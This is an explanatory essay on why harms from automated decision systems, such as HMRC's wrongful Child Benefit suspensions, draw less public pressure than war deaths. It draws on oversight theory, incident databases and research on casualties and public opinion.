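# How the visibility of harm shapes public oversight of automated decision systems

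## War deaths, automated decisions and public oversight

An automated decision system is software, from fixed rules to machine learning, that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people. Governments use these systems to look for benefit fraud, and armies use them to help choose targets. Outsiders can press for a correction only if they learn that a system has done harm, and some harms are much easier to learn of than others. Armies count their dead and the press reports the deaths, which political scientists have long argued wear down public support for a war. Harm from automated decisions is often harder to see because it falls on one household at a time, and many of the people affected never find out that software played a part.

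### A casualty notice and a benefit letter

On 17 July 2026 an enemy attack on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan killed Staff Sgt. Angel S. Rampersad of the US Army. The Department of War's short notice, *DOW Identifies Army Casualty*, gives the soldier's name, age (28), home town (Ozone Park, New York) and unit, and an address for press enquiries. It lists the incident as still under investigation.

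Such notices follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Personnel Casualty Matters, Policies, and Procedures* (2008, amended 2023), which requires the military to promptly notify the next of kin and appoint an officer to help the family. The military then waits 24 hours before releasing anything to the media. One office keeps the official list that names everyone who dies on active duty, and prepares statistics for the president, Congress and the public. Military OneSource, a support service for military families, says the military can also release the cause and manner of death without anyone's consent. But when an employee of a military contractor dies, only the family or the employer may make the death public. The visibility of war deaths therefore depends partly on rules about whose deaths the government announces.

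In the autumn of 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrote to a mother in Belfast to say it had stopped her Child Benefit because she had left for Italy in May and it had no record of her return. She had flown home through Dublin and crossed the land border into Northern Ireland, where nobody checks passports. To get the money back, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, she had to complete a 12-page form and supply bank statements, letters from her child's school and hospital records.

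*HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how the Home Office matched Child Benefit records against airline passenger data and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have emigrated. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each one. Of the matches it investigated, 38% were ineligible claimants. In another 59%, HMRC either confirmed that the claimant was eligible or dropped the enquiry after checking payroll records. In a pilot the year before, experienced staff had checked payroll records before writing to anyone. For the rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

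A stopped payment is a far smaller loss than a death, but the two can be compared by the records they leave. The American military can name every soldier on its list. In the British case, even the published totals differed. The Detail reported 23,489 suspended payments, while *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists a Guardian headline with a figure of 35,000 families. HMRC could not give the auditors an average time for restoring payments.

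### Visibility, salience and attribution

The definition of an automated decision system has to cover cases in which a person issues the decision. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer system or algorithm that helps or replaces human decision making. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) likewise includes processes that only produce information for a human decision, and contrasts this with European data protection law, which reserves its stricter standards for solely automated decisions. The child benefit programme fits the broad definition, whether or not it involved anything that an engineer would call AI. The OECD's entry labels it an AI system, but software inferred that label from news reports.

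Visibility means that people outside the responsible organisation can find out that a harm happened. Salience is how much attention a visible harm gets from the news and the public. HMRC began sending its letters in August 2025, and from then on any recipient could have shown one to a reporter or a member of parliament. The earliest article in the OECD's entry dates from 26 October, so for some weeks the harm was visible but not salient.

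Attribution means tracing a harm to a particular system and the organisation that runs it, and a harm can be widely reported without it. On 28 February 2026 missiles struck a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission held a US airstrike responsible and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). AP (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war and said that more than 120 days later the US government had still not directly accepted the blame. The role of software is even harder to establish. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used a program called the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the school site, while the sources in Semafor's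 *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not published the findings of its own inquiry.

Harm can be hard to attribute even without official silence. Someone who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot may fall ill weeks later, and *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that only the company operating the model can see the exchange that might explain the illness. Responsibility can also be unclear within an organisation. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how teams and levels of management share accountability until nobody has to answer for the outcome. HMRC came close to this. Its letters showed which organisation had stopped the money, but its internal auditors found that no single senior official owned the programme. Staff had decided at a workshop to drop the early payroll check.

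Diffuse harm is harm spread over many people in amounts or forms that each victim may not notice or report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A credit-scoring model gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. The child benefit errors were fairly easy to spot by comparison. Families stopped receiving a regular payment and got a letter explaining why, and the Dublin route produced a cluster of similar complaints in one region. One MP, Dáire Hughes, was representing 14 of the families.

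### From harm to decision

Oversight feedback is the process by which harm becomes known, creates pressure and changes the decisions of those responsible. It has six links: harm, detection, attribution, public record or news, opinion, and decision. The idea that some injuries never get through all the stages of such a process is an old one in the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, traces how people come to perceive an injury ("naming"), hold someone responsible ("blaming") and demand a remedy ("claiming"), and how some people stop at each stage.

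Mengesha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to databases of AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in some definitions, nearly did. An incident enters a database only if it is detectable, someone recognises it as a failure of AI, a record survives, the record reaches a person who reports it, and the database picks up the report and accepts it as within scope. The biases at these six stages multiply. For illustration, if half of the cases reaching each stage passed it, fewer than 2 in 100 would enter the database. Improving one stage therefore does little to increase the recording of a type of harm that the other stages exclude.

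Even the organisations closest to a system have trouble detecting incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that developers and operators may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects at all, which leaves detection to the people affected. Those people can report an incident only if they know something went wrong.

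The child benefit case went through most of the chain in about three months. HMRC began suspending payments in August, and its performance measures, which mostly tracked compliance results, showed it little of what claimants were going through. Calls from claimants rose during October. Press reports followed late in the month, and the National Audit Office later described a loss of public trust. At the end of October HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. It later brought back a simplified payroll check and apologised. For the second rollout in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension. HMRC had already changed course by the time the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons was demanding answers, about three weeks after the first press reports (The Detail, *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*).

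The links need not operate in order, and some may not operate at all. Calls to HMRC and press coverage grew within weeks of each other, and the audit does not separate their effects. HMRC may have acted because its phone lines were busy, because it expected trouble in Parliament, or because its staff could now see the mistake, so a correction after publicity is weak evidence that public opinion caused it.

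Several kinds of actor can take the final decision. The operator can usually move fastest, since it controls the system. Regulators can investigate and sometimes impose penalties, and legislators can question ministers or change the law. Courts and tribunals can grant a remedy to a person who knows enough to bring a case. Voters can remove a government, though they rarely vote on a single benefit programme. These actors' responses may fall well short of fully compensating victims. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

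### Incident reporting and disclosure rules

Lawmakers have two main tools for revealing harm that would otherwise stay hidden, incident reporting and disclosure rules. Incident reporting is the duty or practice of telling an authority or a database about particular harmful events. In medicine it is usually called adverse event reporting (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). A disclosure rule requires an organisation to publish information about its systems, their risks or their results. An incident report is made after a harmful event, but an organisation may have to disclose information every year even if nothing has gone wrong.

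US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose their material risks, including those from AI, and they may face legal liability if their disclosures are misleading. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). A company can therefore comply fully without disclosing harm to other people that will never cost it money.

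Incident reports often reach an authority but not the public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents" to national authorities, a category that mainly covers grave harm that has already occurred. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to pool these reports or share them with the public. Neither California's law on the most advanced AI models nor the New York law that takes effect in 2027 requires public disclosure of incidents.

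A reporting rule can repair different parts of the chain depending on who receives the report. A confidential report can take a harm from detection straight to a regulator's decision, without news coverage or public anger. According to the California report, some schemes allow confidential or anonymous reports to encourage people to come forward. But voters, journalists and other victims learn nothing from such reports, so they cannot tell whether the regulator did its job. Publication informs all of them, but it works only if somebody reads what is published and has some power over the organisation. Allmendinger and colleagues argue more generally that accountability depends on whether those who receive the information can impose consequences. The American casualty notice is unusual because it concerns one event and goes to everybody.

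### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method covers every step from harm to oversight. Theories of public pressure predict which harms should provoke a response, and why, but can't predict how large it will be. Opinion surveys can show whether support for a war falls as deaths rise, but it is hard to separate the effect of the deaths from that of other wartime events, such as defeats. Natural experiments come closer to isolating cause and effect because they compare otherwise similar people, only some of whom were exposed to news of a death through accidents of timing or place.

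Content analysis, the systematic coding of news stories, measures salience directly. It shows what the press reported and how prominently, but not how readers interpreted it. Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence on cause because researchers randomly assign who sees which information about a harm. However, they usually measure attitudes a few minutes later rather than votes or changes in policy.

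Case histories can trace the path from a harm to a decision and show who acted and when. Their weakness is selection on visibility, the bias that arises when a sample includes only cases that had already become public. Redden and colleagues found 61 automated projects that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. Such a list can show how cancellations happen, but not how often harmful systems continue unnoticed.

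Incident databases have the same bias on a larger scale. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit cases, and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Both draw mainly on news articles, so they overrepresent sudden, dramatic events that the press reports in English. A rising count may mean that systems have become more harmful, that more people use them, or that reporters have become more interested in them. The databases are more useful as a minimum, because for most types of harm the true number is unlikely to be lower than the number recorded.

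Records produced under reporting and disclosure rules show what organisations were willing or obliged to admit. Researchers need to compare these records with a second source, such as news reports or an audit, to find what was left out. They also need figures from before a rule took effect, or from similar organisations it did not cover, to tell whether it changed anyone's conduct.

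## Theories of why some harms produce public pressure and others do not

### Fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that the US Congress was supervising government agencies in a way that took less effort, rather than neglecting that duty as scholars had complained. *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, summarizes their reasoning. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain. Members of Congress who want to be re-elected should prefer fire alarms, because other people do the work of watching and every complaint is a chance to win credit with a voter.

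Fire-alarm oversight, as McCubbins and Schwartz describe it, depends on people being able to raise a complaint, so its rules give them access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court and help with acting together. HMRC at least wrote to parents to tell them that their money had stopped and why, but a borrower whose credit score falls because of a postcode gets no such letter. Governments often buy automated decision systems in secret or with little public oversight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, and freedom of information laws do not apply directly to the companies that supply the systems.

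Legislators also have to decide whether to believe the alarm. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, list three flawed ways to learn what an agency is doing. Direct monitoring takes a lot of time, the agency may leave awkward facts out of its own reports, and an informed outsider may mislead legislators for private gain. Legislators who can't tell helpful actions from harmful ones have in effect given up the power they delegated. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, explains that outsiders are credible when they give something up to report, would suffer for lying, or are known by legislators to want the same thing. Unlike an organised industry, which has experts and a reputation to protect, unorganised consumers must first work to understand what the agency did, and they have no reputation to stake on what they report.

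Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, uses an economic model in which an official grants or refuses a benefit and the claimant can complain to the official's superiors. Claimants who are wrongly refused complain, but those who wrongly receive the benefit keep quiet, so an official who fears investigation can stay out of trouble by saying yes. To keep officials honest, the agency's best policy is to ignore some valid complaints and check more of the cases in which nobody complained, which means it investigates more often but corrects fewer mistakes.

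Prendergast assumes that claimants know the right answer in their own case. The mother in Belfast did, because she knew she was at home. A job applicant rejected by a filter usually does not know whether the filter made a mistake, and so may never make the complaint that Prendergast's model depends on.

### Traceability

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist Douglas Arnold asked when voters reward or punish politicians for a policy's effects on them. According to Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* (2024), Arnold held that voters do so only when they notice an effect in their daily lives and can trace it to particular politicians. People notice losing a job, but not a cut of a few cents in the price of bread. To trace an effect, they have to see the government as its cause and then identify a politician or party to hold responsible. This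 is a stricter requirement than attributing the effect to a system and its operator.

Arnold also considered what makes inattentive voters take notice. Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists the size of the effect, how soon it follows the policy, whether it hits people who live near one another, and whether an articulate person takes up the complaint. Politicians understand this and sometimes deliberately break the chain linking them to a policy's effects, for instance by burying an unpopular measure in a huge bill. An automated decision system can lengthen the chain without anyone planning it. For example, a minister approves a crackdown on fraud, officials buy the software, a contractor sets the threshold, and a caseworker's name appears on the letter. *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* describes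 such chains of delegation, in which each person who delegates a task lacks the time and information to check how it is done.

Hamel tested the theory on two American job programmes of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired people and paid them with government cheques. The Public Works Administration paid private construction firms, which did the hiring. Democrats championed both programmes. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of counties in Works Progress spending raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.5 percentage points. Public Works spending had no detectable effect. The comparison is unusually clean, but it concerns jobs rather than injuries, and the shift in votes was modest.

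Other evidence fits Arnold's theory less well. Hamel cites research finding that state tax credits for low earners won votes for the governors who enacted them, even though most recipients barely notice that the money comes from government. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments in which political elites cared whether voters could trace a policy to them, but prospective voters did not. Traceability may therefore work mainly through politicians' fear of blame. They would take care over harms that voters could trace to them and neglect the rest, regardless of how voters would actually have reacted. Traceability can also shield politicians. *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* cites a growing body of work suggesting that identifying the officials who carry out a policy draws attention away from elected politicians,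 and blaming software for a harm could have the same effect.

### Diffuse interests

Victims may do nothing about a harm even when they all know what happened and who did it. The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Ending a harmful practice helps all its victims, including those who did nothing to end it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. In a large group, as Ostrom quotes Olson, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless they are coerced or specially rewarded. Olson called a group latent if no single member's contribution would make a noticeable difference. The organisation causing the harm does not have this problem, because it is a single actor and keeps everything the practice saves.

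But large groups sometimes organise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a small subgroup may gain enough from success to undertake the whole effort itself, even if thousands of others contribute nothing. Charities, trade unions and ambitious lawyers can also take it on. Olson's argument is strongest where none of them has taken an interest. It also applies only to the later stages of the chain from harm to decision, because people cannot free-ride on a campaign about a harm they do not know they share.

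### Events and slow harms

The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that a social condition becomes news only when some part of it takes the form of a definite event. In his example, taken from a handbook for journalists, newspapers are unaware that a broker is heading for ruin, and reporters arrive when a clerk enters his failure in the official docket. Lippmann thought news was most reliable where such records exist, as they do for elections, deaths and share prices. A casualty list is such a record, but no comparable record is made when an error lowers thousands of credit scores by a few points.

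Reporters can themselves turn an ongoing condition into a news event by obtaining a data set, counting the cases and publishing the total. But that work is slow and expensive, and it depends on someone having kept the data.

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon describes slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", such as the spread of toxic waste or the poisons that a war leaves in the soil. By the time people fall ill, the decision that caused the illness may be decades old and news coverage has ended. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) draws a parallel between this kind of harm and the harms caused by algorithms. A chemical plant's weekly release may do little damage on its own, and a neighbour with asthma may be unable to prove what caused it.

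Pollution is also the best counterexample, because governments eventually passed environmental laws. Thomas and Bartolo note that EU environmental law has ways to show harm to society as a whole. Slow harms can create pressure once someone measures them. Whether a harm is "out of sight" also depends on who is looking. People who live beside a refinery may know what it does to them but be unable to get others to pay attention.

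Legal scholars have made a similar case about software. Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, argues that algorithmic harms are everywhere, mostly intangible, and serious only when added together. One app that tracks a person's movements reveals little, but a data broker who combines a hundred sources can reconstruct that person's life. Courts look for a concrete injury and often find none. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* describes a hypothetical city in which software directs investment to thriving districts and sends police to districts with more recorded crime, where the extra officers then record still more. The poorer districts end up worse off, even though no single decision is clearly wrong.

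This argument is hard to test. Lu says that the incidents reported so far are a small fraction of the total, which is plausible, but nobody knows the total. A lack of traces cannot count against a theory that a harm leaves few traces. Researchers need evidence from sources other than complaints and news, such as audits, before they can say whether a particular hidden harm is large or imagined.

### How far the comparison with war holds

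The comparison with war rests on five features of soldiers' deaths. Each death is a distinct event, it is the most severe kind of loss, officials count it, they publish the person's name, and it results from a government's decision to fight. Even in war, only the deaths of a country's own uniformed troops have all five features. The US military does not announce the deaths of contractors, the children who died in Minab were foreign civilians, and a veteran who dies of a toxic exposure 20 years later is not on any wartime list.

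Harms from automated decisions share these features to very different degrees.

| Harm | Distinct event | Severe for each victim | Officially counted | Victims named | Tied to a government decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier's death in war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fatal self-driving car crash | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Weakly |
| Biased hiring filter | Only each rejection | Varies | No | No | Rarely |
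| Wrongful fraud flag on a benefit claim | Yes | Varies | Partly | If the victim speaks out | Yes, at several removes |
| Distorted information environment | No | Unclear | No | No | Varies |

A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is the case most like a soldier's death. It happens at a known time and place and leaves a wreck, the police investigate it as they would any road death, and a bereaved family may speak to reporters. The main difference is who is responsible. A company put the car on the road and the government at most gave permission, so the public is likely to be angry at the company first. The company may then withdraw its cars even if the crash changes no one's vote.

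Harm from a wrongful fraud flag is easier to link to government but much harder to count. Thomas and Bartolo describe the use of ID.me, a service that checks identity by facial recognition, in American unemployment offices. It failed to recognise a claimant named Bill Baine, who went without benefits for months. In the three weeks after the service was introduced, the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40%. Some of those who dropped out were presumably fraudsters, but it is unclear how many were genuine claimants like Baine. The fall is obvious in the statistics, but it could be read as either a major success against fraud or serious harm to the poor.

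People harmed by a biased hiring filter learn very little about the bias from their own experience. Cofone notes in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy* that recruiting tools sometimes disadvantage women because of biased training data. But a rejected woman sees only her own rejection, and most applicants for most jobs are rejected. The bias shows up only when somebody compares the success rates of men and women, and the employer or its software supplier holds those figures. Publishing the success rates might reveal the bias, but a list of rejected applicants' names would not.

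A distorted information environment fits the comparison worst. Thomas and Bartolo say that Facebook played a significant role in elections from the Philippines to Brazil, and that the size of that role may be impossible to quantify. A faked video can be a distinct event, but the gradual loss of trust has no date or list of victims, and it can affect people who never use social media. The lack of public pressure here may not be a failure, since voters could reasonably want evidence that the harm is large before they demand that governments police what people read.

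### Thirty euros a month and three deaths

An example with invented numbers shows how these obstacles combine. A government system wrongly takes 30 euros a month from each of 40,000 people, and a self-driving car crashes and kills three. The deductions total 1.2 million euros a month, or 14.4 million a year. Comparing them with the crash requires a price on lives. At 4 million euros per life, the crash comes to 12 million, which the deductions exceed in the eleventh month. At a higher price they would take longer, and a reader who rejects any such price can still compare the signals that the two harms produce.

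The chances at successive links multiply, as they do for Mengesha and colleagues' database filters.

| Link | Crash | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 20% of victims notice (8,000 people) |
| Attribution | 80% | 5% of those trace the loss to the system (400) |
| Public record or news | 90% | 1% of those get their case on record (4) |
| Opinion | 50% | 5% chance that anyone sees a pattern and the public objects |
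| Decision | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a correction | 18% | About 2.5% |

For the crash, the probability of a correction is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18. For the deductions, each of the 40,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01) of getting the error on record. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%, so the probability of a correction is 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.5, or roughly 0.025. The crash is about seven times as likely to bring a correction, although the deductions cost more.

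Because there are so many victims, some case will almost certainly surface, but no one recognises that four scattered complaints come from one fault. If a charity or a member of parliament collected the cases and raised the chance at the opinion link from 5% to 50%, the deductions would have a 25% chance of correction, higher than the crash's. If instead twice as many victims noticed the loss and nothing else changed, the chance of correction would barely rise. The clustering of the Dublin complaints, and an MP's interest in them, may have helped in the same way that collecting the cases would.

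Olson's problem also arises in this example, because each victim loses only 360 euros a year. If a test case costs 9,000 euros, it would not make sense for one victim to bring it alone, even though winning would save the whole group 14.4 million euros a year. Twenty-five victims together would recover the cost within a year, so a small subgroup could act for everyone if its members could find one another.

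Real cases don't follow this multiplication exactly, because later links can affect earlier ones. A news story can prompt people to recheck their bank statements, so more of them detect the harm, which leads to more stories. A harm that gets past the first few links may then gain public attention very quickly, while a similar one that narrowly fails to do so stays hidden.

### When attention misleads

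More public pressure is not always better, because pressure follows salience, and salience is a poor guide to the size of a harm. Named victims, for example, tend to attract more sympathy than people counted only in statistics. If self-driving cars kill fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do, banning them after one terrible crash will lead to more deaths. Those deaths will happen in ordinary accidents that stories about software will not mention.

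Economists saw this problem in older forms of regulation, and their explanations do not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that politicians who rely on easily obtained signals from the media, interest groups and unhappy constituents will get biased and inconsistent decisions from regulators, because the signals are too coarse for the complexity of what is regulated. Noll (2016), in *Reforming Risk Regulation*, finds that governments set no coherent priorities among risks and control some far more strictly than others, and traces this partly to how citizens and their representatives handle the prospect of catastrophe.

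Complaints can also make officials too lenient. In Prendergast's model, an official may approve everybody to avoid complaints. After a scandal over wrongful fraud flags, a benefits agency may stop looking for fraud. The taxpayers who bear the cost are another latent group, and they have no letter to show a reporter.

### Oversight without public pressure

Public anger is only one route to a correction. Selin (2023) reports in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress supervises the executive more often and in more ways than scholars had recognised. Feinstein finds in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. A court can strike down a practice after one person sues. HMRC's internal auditors found a gap in responsibility that no claimant could have discovered from a letter.

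Routine checks are especially good at finding common small harms, which alarms miss. Suppose that the 40,000 people in the example are among a million claimants. An auditor who picks 100 files at random should expect to find four errors, as many as the complaints produced, and has a 98% chance of finding at least one. The sample would also suggest that about 4% of all payments are wrong, which the complaints could not show. A random check of 100 car journeys would almost certainly miss the fatal crash, so alarms are better suited to rare severe harms.

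These institutions also have limits. Direct monitoring is expensive, as Lupia and McCubbins point out, and somebody has to choose what to examine. Publicity can influence that choice, and the National Audit Office's report on child benefit came after the press coverage. Internal reviews may also examine the wrong thing. Cofone argues that data protection law mostly checks whether organisations followed set procedures, whereas a driver can be liable for a negligent crash even after obeying the speed limit. An audit can find a problem only if the files contain the relevant information. A wrong deduction can show up in a check of 100 benefit payments, but checking 100 job applications will not reveal a bias against women if nobody recorded which applicants were women.

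## Opinion surveys and natural experiments on war casualties

Visible harm should be most likely to affect public opinion when soldiers die. Political scientists have looked for this effect in polls, election results and natural experiments for more than fifty years. Many have found that support for a war falls as deaths rise, but they disagree about which deaths matter and whether people react to the deaths themselves or to what the deaths suggest about how the war is going.

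### Why early casualties cost the most support

The American political scientist John Mueller started the debate with *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), which compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars. Support for both wars fell with the logarithm of total American casualties. Miller (2007) quotes Mueller's summary that support dropped by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew by a factor of ten. Casualties normally include the wounded as well as the dead.

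The formula is support = a − 15 × log₁₀(casualties), where a sets the starting level. The table assumes, for illustration, that 75% of the public supports a war after 100 casualties.

| Total casualties | Support | Further casualties per point of support lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | |
| 1,000 | 60% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 45% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 30% | 6,000 |

A rise in total casualties from 100 to 1,000 lowers support for a war as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000. A battle with 500 casualties lowers support by 2.6 points if the total beforehand was 1,000, but by only 0.3 points if it was 10,000.

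In a later passage that Econlib reproduces, Mueller explained that reluctant supporters turn against a war quickly, and that the decline slows once only a harder core remains. He did not attribute this pattern to the public growing callous. Summarizing his book in *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?*, Bahador and Walker add that even the harder core loses confidence when losses reach the tens of thousands.

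Mueller's curve could reflect the passage of time rather than the effect of casualties, because a running total of casualties can only go up as a war goes on. People may tire of a long war whatever its casualties, and many wars begin with a burst of patriotic support, known as a rally effect, that fades within months.

### Recent deaths and local deaths

In *War, casualties, and public opinion* (1998), Scott Gartner and Gary Segura reanalyzed Mueller's polls using a measure of recent losses, which, unlike the total, can fall. They compared casualties over the previous 120 days with those over the 120 days before that. Recent casualties explained opinion better than the total did when losses were accelerating, but the total was the better predictor when losses were slowing. This may be because a quiet month gives opponents of a war little reason to forgive the earlier losses.

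*Uplifting Manhood* (Althaus 2014) describes the prevailing view that recent casualties matter more than cumulative ones. For the Iraq war, however, Bahador and Walker found that cumulative deaths explained the fall in support better than monthly deaths, whether losses were rising or falling. They averaged 439 polls by month from March 2003 to December 2008, during which 4,221 American soldiers died and support fell from about 70% to 35%. In May 2007, for example, 126 soldiers died and support stood at 34%. By December, monthly deaths had fallen to 23, but support had recovered only to 37%.

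Their figures also follow a curve like Mueller's, but steeper. Between April 2003 and December 2004, deaths grew almost tenfold, from 139 to 1,335, and support dropped 30 points, from 74% to 44%. Support fell only 9 more points over the next 2,886 deaths. Some of the early fall would probably have happened anyway, because support had jumped by up to 20 points in the months before the invasion.

Comparing places rather than months avoids the problem of time, since every county in a country has been at war for equally long. Gartner, Segura and Michael Wilkening (1997) did this with California's losses in Vietnam and found that a county's casualties were related to its residents' views of the president's war policy, especially early in the war. Gartner and Segura (2021) extended the approach and found that casualties sorted by date and home town explain opinion better than the logarithm of the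 national total.

Musgrave's *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* reviews work by other researchers who applied the idea to elections. David Karol and Edward Miguel compared the change in George W. Bush's vote between 2000 and 2004 with each state's rate of dead and wounded in Iraq. They estimated that without the war he would have won seven more states and 52.3% of the national vote instead of 50.7%. Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen studied the 2006 Senate elections, when most counties had not yet lost anyone in battle. A much higher death count in a county (by two standard deviations) reduced the vote for Republican incumbents by more than two points.

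Christian Grose and Bruce Oppenheimer found a similar pattern in that year's House elections. Democrats gained about one extra point for every two deaths in a district, but only where a Republican held the seat. Democrats who had voted for the war did not lose votes in this way. Arnold's theory of traceability predicts this difference, because voters could connect the war to the president's party much more easily than to an individual Democrat's vote in Congress.

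These effects are large enough to decide a close election but too small to defeat a popular president. They may also understate the war's total effect, because comparing counties leaves out anything that moved the whole country equally. Karol and Miguel acknowledged that they could not rule out that the war helped Bush nationally. Such comparisons also cannot fully exclude the possibility that places with many losses differed from the rest in some other way that affected the vote.

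### Expected success and party leaders

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued instead in 2005 that Americans will put up with deaths in a war they expect to win. In an earlier version of the claim, quoted by History News Network, Gelpi and Feaver described the public as "defeat-phobic, not casualty-phobic".

Their evidence came from the first twenty months of the Iraq war. Bush's approval rose as deaths accumulated during the invasion, but fell as they accumulated during the occupation. Between June and November 2004, after the United States had handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government, deaths had no measurable effect on his approval. If people were reacting only to the number of dead, the relationship should not have changed direction. In the researchers' own surveys, belief that the war would succeed was the best predictor of how many deaths a person would tolerate.

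Adam Berinsky and James Druckman doubted that the surveys could show cause and effect, because someone who already supports a war is likely to tell a pollster both that it will succeed and that further deaths are acceptable. Optimism may therefore result from support for the war. Gelpi and Reifler defended their measure but agreed that the question needed more work. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) gave Gelpi and Reifler some support, finding that the prospect of victory also had an effect in the Korean and Vietnam wars.

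According to Musgrave, Erik Voeten and Paul Brewer found in week-by-week polling that new casualties in Iraq changed people's view of how well the war was going but had little direct effect on whether they supported it. This suggests that casualties matter mainly as information about the war's progress.

Berinsky argued that most people take their position on a war from the party leaders they trust, and that many do not know how many soldiers have died. American losses were far heavier in the Second World War than in Iraq, but the leaders of both parties backed the earlier war and public support held. Party leaders divided over Iraq, and their voters followed them. Bahador and Walker describe a 2005 survey by Berinsky in which information about casualties had little or no effect on support for the Iraq war.

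Gerald Fox's study of Bush's approval ratings from 2001 to 2008 is consistent with both accounts. Approval fell as the logarithm of deaths rose among Democrats and independents, but not among Republicans. This suggests that publishing figures may not be enough to create pressure. If Berinsky is right, publishing a count of people wrongly accused of benefit fraud will change few minds until a politician with a following takes up their case.

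### Interviews before and after a death

None of the studies above could fully separate the effects of deaths from those of the other bad news that tends to come with them. *Losing on the Home Front* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2024, *American Journal of Political Science*) came closer by using accidents of timing.

The opinion data come from an international survey by the Pew Research Center. Between 2007 and 2011, it asked people in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United States whether NATO should keep troops in Afghanistan until the situation had stabilised or remove them as soon as possible. Each round of interviews took days or weeks. If a roadside bomb killed two British soldiers halfway through the British interviews, people who answered the following week could have heard about the deaths, unlike those who answered the week before. The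 two groups should otherwise be much the same.

Fetzer and colleagues put this comparison into an equation:

W = α × D + β × X + γ + ε

W is 1 if a person wants the troops out and 0 if not. D is the number of soldiers from that person's own country who died through enemy action in the past seven days. X stands for age, gender, education and income. γ is a separate baseline for each country and year, so the equation compares people only with others from the same country and year. ε is everything left over. α, the number of interest, is the effect of one more death.

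In a working paper with 26,776 respondents, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2023) estimated that each additional death raised support for withdrawal by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of about 54%. The final manuscript has 26,690 respondents and the same estimate. It also counts newspaper articles that mention Afghanistan or Kabul. The table gives the effect of one more death in the past week, with standard errors in brackets.

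| Type of death | Support for withdrawal, in percentage points | Newspaper articles, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Own soldier, enemy action | +0.8 (0.3) | +0.108 (0.042) |
| Own soldier, accident or natural causes | −0.6 (0.8) | −0.039 (0.064) |
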